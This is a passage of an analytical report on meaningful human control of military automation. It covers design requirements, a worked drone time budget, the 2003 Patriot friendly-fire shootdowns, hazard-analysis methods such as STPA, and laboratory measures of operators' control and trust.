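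Two of these conditions are easy to turn into requirements, since a ship can measure its distance from land and, by radar, the speed of a target. It is harder to guarantee that targets are clear, because automatic guns of this kind will also destroy friendly objects that fit the profile. Somebody therefore has to keep friendly aircraft away while the automatic mode is on, and that requirement applies to the crew and its procedures, not to the manufacturer. For some systems the domain may be empty, so no use of them is acceptable, and Van Diggelen and colleagues would in effect ban those systems.

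Software can enforce some of the limits. A geofence keeps a vehicle inside or outside an area on a map, and envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard moral limits as the hardest to enforce. For example, a drone that can reliably stay 150 metres above a village can't reliably detect whether its presence frightens the people there.

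### Dividing the work

Engineers next decide which tasks and powers to give to people and which to machines. They can start from the five team design patterns. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a test from Flemisch's work on human-machine systems: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

The drone's operator might fail this test in a way that wouldn't show on an organisational chart. The operator is responsible for the villagers' privacy and has the authority to make the drone climb, but lacks the ability to do so while busy with a second drone. Designers can improve that ability with an earlier warning or a better display. If they can't, they should give part of the responsibility to someone else, such as the officer who assigned both drones to one person.

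Operators' ability can also decline after the design is finished. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who lose awareness and skill because an automated car leaves them so little to do. An allocation that passes the test in its first month of service may therefore fail it a year later unless operators regularly practise taking over.

### What each partner needs from the other

People often help each other with tasks that either could do alone, and a simple division of work leaves this out. Johnson et al., in *Coactive Design*, therefore build their method on interdependence. Dependence is hard when one partner cannot do the task without the other, and soft when help only makes the result quicker or more reliable. Help also creates new needs. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

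The engineers draw up a table with a row for each small task and the knowledge, skills and resources it takes. For every way of sharing a task, they mark how well the performer could manage alone and how much a partner could contribute. They choose which kinds of help to support and then specify these needs:

- Observability: each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
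- Predictability: each partner acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- Directability: each partner can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Johnson et al. illustrate this with an earlier robot, built by Fong, that could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over one. A person could help, but only if they could see the obstacle, the robot asked before going on, and the answer changed what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That may be fine when a robot meets a rock, but not when a drone reaches the village boundary, so engineers should add a fourth item to the table for what happens if the help doesn't arrive.

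Johnson et al.'s team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and came first of the 26 teams that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. The network added a delay of at least half a second, so an operator could do little to keep the robot balanced, and the team left balance to the robot. The operator recognised the hose, which was easy for a person, and either the operator or the robot could position the robot's hand. One win doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their software and skill. The contest also involved no enemy and no moral decisions.

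### From interviews to interface requirements

*Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that forces were not systematically applying research on automation when they bought systems, and offered a set of general requirements drawn from that research. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) then explained how to adapt these requirements to a particular system. Most of these researchers worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government.

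The requirements fall into ten themes. Three are observability, predictability and directability, as in coactive design. Four more describe how partners work together: directing attention to what matters, exploring the solution space (comparing courses of action), adaptability, and common ground (shared beliefs and intentions). The others are calibrated trust (knowing when to rely on the machine), information presentation and the design process.

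The method has three steps. First, engineers interview at least three to five experts for each role, for about ninety minutes each, and ask about surprises, improvisation and what an expert notices that others miss. Then they label each useful passage in their notes with one or more themes. Finally, they write requirements, either by making general ones more specific or by deriving new ones from the interviews. For an automated telescope, the general requirement that an operator can redirect the machine's tasks became two specific ones: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

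In interviews about a tool for planning army movements, someone wanted to overrule the software's choice of route because a dry creek bed can become impassable after three days of rain. An engineer who had only read about directability would probably not have thought of this. *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming* (Dominguez, McDermott and Brown, 2020) describes a similar process for AI that helps commanders compare possible plans.

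Ordinary rules for usable software do not cover all of this. Morey, Walli and colleagues say in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023) that designers urgently need additional rules for machines that behave like active partners, and that forty years of guidance has not had large-scale impact. McDermott and colleagues therefore also provide questions for checking a finished design. When they tried these on a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, they found that users could see how the software was progressing, but some plans appeared on the screen without explanation and users had to investigate why.

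Engineers need to choose carefully among the general requirements because, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge, some contradict each other. One also conflicts with envelope protection, because it forbids automation from hindering an operator who thinks it necessary to exceed the system's normal limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would likewise let people decide when a system should leave its moral domain. A sensible compromise is to decide for each limit whether the operator can override it. The drone's operator might be able to override the height limit after recording a reason, but not the ban on flying over a neighbouring country.

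Another weakness of the interviews is that they only reach people who use the system or know the job, and not the villagers who live where the drone flies. Engineers who skip the analysis of values and go straight to the interviews will end up with a drone that is easy and pleasant to operate but that villagers may still find intolerable.

### Four properties and three circles of people

Engineers can check a design against four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions. First, the system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it. Second, people and AI have compatible understandings of the task, the setting and each other's abilities. The drone would lack this property if its operator believed it would wait at the village boundary for approval, but it flew on.

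The third property is that the relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The fourth is an explicit link between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences, such as setting the height limit, should know at the time that they answer for it. If something goes wrong, an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to it, so somebody has to record them. This fourth property is stricter than tracing, which one well-informed person can satisfy.

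Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each of the four properties as a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee control. They do not say how much of each is enough. Checking for the properties therefore rules out only the worst designs. The check may also need adjusting for war, since their examples are automated cars and hiring software.

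Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, focuses more on who can fix a design that falls short. Calvert, who works on transport at Delft University of Technology, derived nine principles from a review of research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. The framework has three circles around the machine. The inner circle contains the user and perhaps a remote supervisor, the middle one contains designers, trainers and the immediate surroundings, and the outer one contains government, regulators and society.

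People in the inner circle improve control mostly by learning from experience, while those further out make deliberate changes, such as a software update, a course or a new rule. If operators keep responding to the drone too late, practice may save a few seconds, but fixing a larger delay requires a designer to move the alert or a commander to assign fewer drones.

Calvert also counts the machine's own learning as a way to improve control. That is doubtful, because a machine that changes itself may perform better but become harder for its operator to predict. Redundancy, meaning a backup for when a person or component fails, is a more useful addition, and Calvert found it missing from existing theory. The framework does not cover the technical design that would make a machine respond to human reasons.

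### People and machines in one model

Large defence projects have thousands of requirements, and a change to one can undermine others without anyone noticing. In model-based systems engineering, engineers keep the requirements in a computer model instead of a stack of documents. The model also contains the system's components, the activities they perform, and the information that flows between them. It links every requirement to the parts that satisfy it and to the test that checks it.

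Such a model can include the operator alongside the drone and the radio. The drone has a speed and a battery life, and the operator has a level of training, a response time and a workload limit. If somebody adds a second drone, the model can show that both drones now depend on the same operator at the same moment. *The machine as a partner* likewise aims for a single representation of human and machine attributes. It presents PRODEC, a design method that combines systems engineering, AI and human-centred design.

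Including a person in a system model can make human performance look more predictable than it is. A figure of 20 seconds for an operator to regain awareness looks as certain as a battery life of two hours, but a tired operator may take 40 seconds. Modellers should therefore enter a range and state its source. Leaving people out of the model is worse, because the project then treats them as available immediately and at all times.

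### Forty seconds to the village

Such a model can be used to calculate a time budget, which is how long the operator has to act. In an example with invented figures, a surveillance drone flying low at 15 metres per second sends an alert 600 metres from a village, so the operator has 600 ÷ 15 = 40 seconds to send it up or away.

| Stage | One drone | Busy with a second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 s | 5 s |
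| Link delay, both ways | 2 s | 2 s |
| Finishing with the second drone | 0 s | 15 s |
| Regaining awareness | 20 s | 20 s |
| Deciding and giving the command | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | **37 s** | **52 s** |
| **Left over from 40 s** | **3 s** | **−12 s** |

With one drone, the operator's command arrives 3 seconds before the drone would cross the boundary, when it is still 45 metres away. The drone needs nearly all of that distance to turn, because a winged drone banking at 30 degrees at this speed has a turning radius of about 15² ÷ (9.8 × tan 30°), or 40 metres. If the operator has to deal with a second drone first, the command arrives 12 seconds late, when the first drone is 180 metres past the boundary.

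Restoring the 3-second margin requires 55 seconds in total. The drone could send its alert from 825 metres away (55 × 15), or slow to about 11 metres per second (600 ÷ 55) if it can still fly at that speed. A second operator would remove the 15-second wait, but only if they followed the flight closely enough to take over without a long briefing. Even if a better display cut the time for regaining awareness from 20 seconds to 12, the command would still come 4 seconds late.

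Making the alert interrupt the other task is riskier. It saves the 15 seconds, but the operator has to abandon the second drone, which may also be approaching a village, and will then need time to regain awareness of its flight.

The best change is probably to have the drone circle outside the village until somebody answers. That removes the deadline, and a slow answer only uses up battery life. Planners could also forbid low flight over the village, since it is on the map. Neither change works when soldiers in the village need the drone overhead to warn them of an attack. The force still needs a timing requirement for that mission.

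An average response time is not enough for that requirement. If the average is 52 seconds, the operator will take longer in roughly half of cases, and an alert at 825 metres leaves almost no extra time. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, 95% of them will be no more than about 8 seconds above the average. To allow for these, the drone has to send its alert 52 + 8 + 3 = 63 seconds ahead, or 945 metres from the village. A hazard analysis might reveal other causes of delay.

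McDermott and colleagues set a general requirement that automation direct attention "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively". The budget puts a number on "enough time" and adds a test, which requires the first drone to turn away before it reaches the boundary in at least 95% of trials with two drones.

### Whether a requirement can contain moral judgement

One objection to these calculations is that they avoid the real problem, because nobody can specify moral judgement in advance. An engineer cannot, for example, write a formula for weighing a family's privacy against a possible ambush. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They accept that people disagree about morals and that moral considerations are hard to measure, so the boundaries of a moral domain will stay blurred. The twelve experts' differing ratings of moral sensitivity support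 this view.

The timing requirement gives a person the chance to judge without dictating the conclusion, much as the rules of a trial ensure that a jury hears the evidence and has time to discuss it. If moral judgement matters and nobody can automate it, that is a reason to specify the conditions it needs, because a contractor under pressure to save money won't provide them unasked.

The objection is still partly right, because setting the numbers involves moral choices. Requiring a 95% success rate means accepting that one flight in twenty will enter the village before the operator has settled the matter. Somebody also decided that a height of 150 metres protects privacy well enough. These choices look technical once they are in a contract, so the force should have a commander or an official approve each one, and record the reason next to the number.

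Contractors also tend to focus on what the customer will measure. A ministry can time an operator's response, but it is much harder to test whether a junior operator feels free to turn the drone away when a senior officer wants the pictures. In such cases, the requirement can specify a process, such as having soldiers and civilian representatives review difficult scenarios before each new kind of mission.

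A system can pass every test and still be designed or used unethically. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that meaningful human control does not stop people from doing this knowingly. For some missions, analysts will also find that no amount of time or information would let an operator judge well. The moral operational design domain is then empty, so more detailed requirements won't help and the system should not be used for those missions.

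## How teams lose control and how engineers look for the causes

An operator can follow every rule and still lose control of a weapon. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the American crew of a Patriot air-defence battery followed their rules of engagement and shot down a British Tornado. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 fighter. The two incidents killed three aircrew, and the inquiries produced an unusually full record of how human control of a highly automated weapon can fail.

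### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

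The British inquiry found many causes outside the crew's control. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could also have checked for an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider air traffic. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriots were.

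| Dimension of control | What the crew had | Where the weakness came from |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | They could hold fire, but doctrine favoured firing early | Training and unit culture |
| Ability to affect behaviour | They decided whether to launch, using criteria that others had programmed | Software design |
| Time | About a minute | The speed of a real missile, and the firing doctrine |
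| Understanding of the situation | Poor, with no wide air picture | Equipment in transit and missing codes |
| Understanding of the system | Poor, because they had learned to trust its classifications | Test results that never reached training |
| Ability to predict | Poor, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Training in generic threats and set drills |

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds, not a minute. Even if they had a minute, they had no good way to use it.

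### Causes that built up over twenty years

Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, came from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, revisited this history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Automatic fire was reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot works lower, where the air is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the mode.

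This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each engagement, so they switched to automatic. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional report put its success against Scuds below 9%. The Army still left the war confident in the automatic mode and reduced its operators' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without success.

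Other warnings had as little effect. Operational tests showed that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training didn't cover this. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had already revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. Each upgrade added automation and operators gradually became supervisors, but the Army's human-factors assessors kept evaluating Patriot much as they would a manually operated system. They often labelled the problems they noticed as training issues, and most of those went unfixed.

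Hawley had predicted trouble, so he may see the accidents as more foreseeable than they were at the time. But the 1984 guidance and the test reports do not depend on hindsight.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that there would be another check before any launch. This precaution contributed to the second accident. Radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. A missile launched at the false target hit the F/A-18.

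### The main routes to losing control

Automation bias develops because checking a machine that is usually right takes effort and rarely changes the answer, so each skipped check seems reasonable. The Patriot crews picked up this habit largely from their training, in which they were taught to trust the system.

A crew should also trust a warning less when real threats are rare, because a larger share of warnings will be false. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose that a system mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. It would give about two false warnings and nine true ones, so about 82% of its warnings would be right. If the enemy had fired only one missile, two warnings in three would have been false.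 Testers could easily miss the problem, because a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 95% chance of producing no false warning. The error rate is invented, and many sorties never passed a Patriot, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

This is one way a change of context can undermine control. The board wrote that automatic operation and trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The machine's warnings can become much less trustworthy even if its error rate stays the same.

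Too little work is as dangerous as too much. Major General Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors who have lost awareness or skill through idleness need time to recover it, so a handover that looks prompt on a diagram comes too late. Overload has much the same result, because an overloaded operator also cannot form an independent judgement before the machine acts.

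Operators need to understand a machine's weaknesses so that they know when to trust it. Telling them to be more suspicious will not solve the problem, because they may then disregard correct information, as the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The tactical director's order shows that a small misunderstanding can be enough for a team to lose control, since anyone who knew that the batteries were in automatic mode would have worded it differently.

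When communications fail, operators can lose contact with people who might have caught a mistake. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases housing American troops, and its air defences expected retaliation. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relay, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and sought authorisation, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the request, and the operator had about ten seconds to decide alone.

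An enemy can cause several of these failures on purpose. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check each object on the screen, and the enemy sends a decoy every 10 seconds. After five minutes, 30 decoys have arrived and the operator has checked 15. A real missile that joins the queue then will wait five minutes to be checked. The crew can fall further behind or switch to automatic, but an enemy who has studied the automatic rules can plan around them, for example by imitating the flight path of something harmless. An enemy can also exploit cautious rules. If a drone waits outside a village until its operator answers, anyone who can jam the signal can keep it waiting.

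### The operator who takes the blame

An Army board found that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A person in this position may be a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame and so shields the designers and commanders. This can happen only if the operator has enough formal authority to look responsible but too little time, information or training to have prevented the outcome.

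The director is only a partial example, because the order was ambiguous and the director could have found out which mode the batteries were in. A useful test is whether another competent officer, with the same training and the same screens, would probably have given the same order. If so, reprimanding the director does not protect the next officer from the same mistake. It may also make the cause harder to find, because investigators who have already blamed someone have less reason to ask why "ready" meant "fire".

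Iranian officials likewise blamed human error for the loss of the airliner. Bode and Watts object that even well-trained crews make snap decisions with such systems, and that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often bear responsibility for failures of design and organisation.

### What air defence has done to human control

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude from these cases that human control has become meaningless in some situations, in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate as fast as the systems work, and decades of handing tasks to machines have reduced what people mean by "control". Although no government announced this as policy, militaries have come to treat a minimal human role as normal, and Bode and Watts fear that this practice will undercut any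 treaty that demands more.

They want international law to require that, in each targeting decision, operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. The operators who fired on the Tornado did not fully meet any of these requirements.

Defenders of Patriot point to its results. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army statement on its own investigation, reported that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged and had undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and judged the missile defence a substantial success overall. Even Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack can overwhelm people who stay too closely involved, and that such attacks call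 for a high level of automation. A defender could add that people exercise a form of control beforehand by setting the criteria and choosing the mode.

These results show that the weapon worked against missiles, but not whether people controlled it. Prior control is a better argument, and a strong one for a gun like the Goalkeeper in open water. It was weak over Kuwait because the criteria didn't separate friends from enemies. Hawley also reports that officials confidently declared the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" satisfied when it meant little more than having someone at the console.

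Bode and Watts chose to study systems that had failed disastrously, so their study cannot show how often operators lose control on ordinary days. The claim that militaries accept a token human role is also hard to reconcile with the US Air Force's response to the F/A-18 shootdown. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. A force that relies on a weapon faster than people may be able to restore the human role only by giving up much of the weapon's usefulness.

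### Examining the exchanges between person and machine

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by dividing a system into components and asking how each might fail. This method would catch the Tornado's faulty IFF but would probably miss the order to bring the launchers to ready, because the radio, the launchers and the automatic mode all worked as designed.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) examine the exchanges between people and machines instead. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project, when designers can still change things cheaply. The analysts first draw a diagram of activities, with a separate lane for each person or machine. Each observes, orients, decides and acts in its own cycle, possibly at a very different speed from the others. The analysts then mark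 every point where information or an instruction crosses from one lane to another. They attach general failure modes to each crossing, reword these for the specific system, and trace the causes and effects of each failure.

The failure modes come from two sets of questions, one about the user's intent and the other about six properties of the machine's output. The questions about intent cover whether the user relies on the output as the designer meant, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. The air-defence examples below are invented.

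| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The system labels too many aircraft as missiles |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Most errors involve aircraft coming in to land |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two identical tracks get different labels |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A slight turn changes "friend" to "missile" |
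| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubt and report it? | A doubtful track gets the same symbol as a certain one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the design limits? | Labels become useless when a new type of aircraft appears |

Larwood and colleagues try this on an invented assistant for air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing. When an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, the assistant recommends a new landing order, and the controller can accept it or use another plan. One failure at this crossing is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. Tracing this failure forward shows that the controller may either stop consulting the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it. Tracing it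 back shows that the cause may be unusual data at the edge of what the designers planned for, or a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input.

The example shows how one fault can produce either too much trust or too little, so a cure for one may worsen the other. The six properties do not include whether a person can understand the output in time, although that is the failure that matters most in this case. Larwood and colleagues say their lists are not exhaustive, and they offer no fixed method for tracing. Applied to the Tornado, the framework would direct engineers to the symbol on the crew's screen. They would find the missing codes and the return route only if somebody had thought to include the airspace planners in the diagram.

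### Accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the whole system. It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, which may occur without any component failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the way, so the software, as designed, switched to a missile in a better position, which was live.

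Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied STPA with US Army funding to a system in which software plans the flights of several drones and one operator approves or denies each plan. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them.
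2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what, what feedback comes back, and what each controller believes about the rest of the system.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give it, give it when it is wrong, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

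One unsafe command was an approval given too late. A plan may become urgent while it waits, with nothing to alert the operator. The software may also revise the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking a version. Or the situation may change between approval and take-off. A test of the operator's reaction time would probably have revealed none of these three scenarios. The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

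In the F/A-18 case, analysts at the third step would identify "bring launchers to ready" as an unsafe order when the batteries are in automatic mode and the track is false. At the fourth, they would ask why a competent director might still give it. This would lead them to examine the director's mistaken belief about the mode and any feedback that could have corrected it. The analysis is much easier in hindsight.

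Ordinary STPA looks at one command at a time, but teams can also go wrong through combinations of commands. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts a supervisor, who sets a goal and intervenes, with collaborators who change roles and authority as they work. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extended STPA to cover gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. For example, if an operator hands a drone to a colleague who hasn't yet accepted it, nobody is in charge of it, though neither has given a wrong command. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

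Norwegian defence researchers have used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, on a real training course. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied operators who managed up to three drones and took turns directing the mission and handling the aircraft. During role changes, some couldn't tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion. Alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators, and they were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise. The researchers recommended clearer signs of who has authority and more practice with changing scenarios. Their analysis centres on two sessions on one day, one cut short by high winds, so it gives little idea of how common the problems are or whether the remedies work.

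Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so the 130 scenarios aren't ranked by likelihood. Analysts also can't examine every context, since just ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations for each command. Kopeikin added causes to an existing analysis, which shows that a finished list may be incomplete.

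For Patriot, though, acting on the causes was harder than finding them. An investigator of the 2003 losses told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. When the Army later tested upgraded software, crews again shot down friendly aircraft in the trials, and Hawley reports that the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. A hazard analysis is of limited use unless someone has the authority to hold a system back until its designers have dealt with the findings.

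## How human control is measured, and what experiments have found

A hazard analysis shows how a team might lose control of a machine, but an official deciding whether to withhold a system from use also needs to know how often its users lose control. Researchers have begun to measure this in laboratories, mostly with small groups and often with civilians. The larger military trials have mainly measured whether AI makes staff faster and more accurate, but a team can improve at both while its members lose control of the machine.

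### Three measures of control

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for testing a design in the laboratory, before a failure can harm anyone:

- Experienced control is how far people feel in control when they work with the machine. Researchers find this out with questionnaires and interviews.
- Moral ability is whether the person who made a decision had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and to understand what was morally at stake.
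- Values evaluation is whether the team's behaviour matched the person's own moral values. Nobody can observe these values directly, so researchers ask people afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

Experienced control is the easiest measure to collect, but a person can feel in control without having it. Suppose a search robot's radio link fails without warning, and its route planner happens to turn left wherever the operator presses "left". The operator will report excellent control. Conversely, an officer who set careful limits before a mission and then watched in silence may report little control, although those limits determined everything the robot did.

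Moral ability is closer to NATO's working description of control, because it concerns the conditions for an informed choice. As a measure, it can mislead because people don't always use the ability they have. An operator with a clear picture and a full minute to decide may still accept a recommendation without reading it. Moral ability is also harder to measure for prior control, which requires a planner to predict the moral context accurately enough. Researchers could ask planners to list the situations they expect, then compare the list with what the machine encounters, though luck would again affect the score.

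Values evaluation is prone to hindsight bias, since people tend to approve of decisions that turned out well, whoever made them. Its results also depend on whose values the researchers ask about. For example, an operator who cares little about privacy will be satisfied with a drone that films families in their yards.

### Situation awareness, workload and trust

To measure situation awareness, researchers often freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator where everything is, what it is doing and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This works well for positions and speeds, but an operator can answer every question correctly and still not know that the building ahead is a school if none of the questions covered it. The operator can also tell from the questions what the researchers consider important, and may watch those things more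 closely after the first pause.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their effort, frustration and performance. They may also record heart rate, or add a simple second task and see how much the operator slows down. A low workload score may mean that the operator has attention to spare for an emergency, or that the operator has stopped following what the machine does.

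HFM-319, a NATO research group, found that cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes, is hard to measure in large, mobile exercises. Running up a hill raises a soldier's pulse whatever the mental load, and it is impractical to stop several hundred people every ten minutes to fill out a questionnaire. The methods therefore work best in a quiet laboratory, where the load is least like that of a real operation.

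Researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by counting how often they accept the machine's advice. Neither method is enough to establish whether the trust is justified, because that also depends on how reliable the machine is. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) recommend asking about trust in studies of control, but warn that trust and control are distinct. Someone may trust a machine completely but have no influence over it.

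Trust research has mostly assumed that a person supervises a capable machine and needs the right information at the right time. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting, Chiou and Lee consider this too narrow. In complex work people often have to decide without the information they want, and too much information can tire them until they hand the decision to the machine. Chiou and Lee propose measuring "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. A very fast answer may score well on performance but poorly on responsivity if it interrupts the operator at a bad moment.

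Chiou and Lee started with fifteen known problems between people and machines and grouped them into five criteria: whether the machine has the resources for its task and reports when it lacks them, anticipates its partner's needs, makes the division of work clear, interprets its surroundings correctly, and puts shared goals first. The last criterion can conflict with human control. A machine that puts the commander's goals ahead of its operator's would score well on it, but the operator would have less control over the machine, and the commander might not know that the goals conflicted. Chiou and Lee have compared the criteria with earlier research and plan to test them on people.

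### The virtual-reality trial

The most relevant military experiment is also one of the smallest, with eight soldiers. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited them to their laboratory to try out the mission after the explosion in the block of flats, with the same teams of three soldiers and five robots. The soldiers walked through the scene on a treadmill in virtual-reality equipment. The scenario included the robot out of sight and the lost network connection, as well as a house search that a robot carried out partly by itself and a robot that helped to sort casualties. The designers gave the robots the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years.

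Soldiers objected to the workload of approving many of a robot's activities. They also said that they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. When they could see a robot, they found it hard to tell whether it was one of theirs. The researchers responded with a requirement to show soldiers where each robot is and what it is doing.

A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake. They wanted robots to play a supporting role and people to be responsible for decisions. They doubted that a robot could sort casualties without human judgement, and pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground may miss a victim a standing soldier would see. They expected trust to grow slowly with training and experience, and to disappear quickly.

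The soldiers also said that missions seldom go entirely to plan, which makes their complaint about workload harder to solve. The researchers suggest putting more effort into prior control so that soldiers have fewer requests to approve during the mission, but this relies more on a plan that, by the soldiers' own account, will usually need changing. The researchers also suggest preparing instructions for likely deviations, though these can cover only the deviations that planners foresee.

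The trial gathered opinions about experienced control. It did not score moral ability, compare two designs or count how often a soldier lost control of a robot, so it is not evidence that soldiers can control such a team. This limited scope was reasonable at such an early stage, because the researchers wanted a feel for the work and ideas for the next design.

### How much eight people can show

If the researchers had scored control and all eight soldiers had kept it, the result would still have proved little. If the true chance that a soldier loses control is p, the chance that all eight keep it is (1 − p)⁸. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.31, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit on p. A design with which nearly one soldier in three loses control could therefore still produce a perfect result.

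Small trials are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a fault affects 30% of soldiers, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) that at least one soldier in a trial of eight will run into it.

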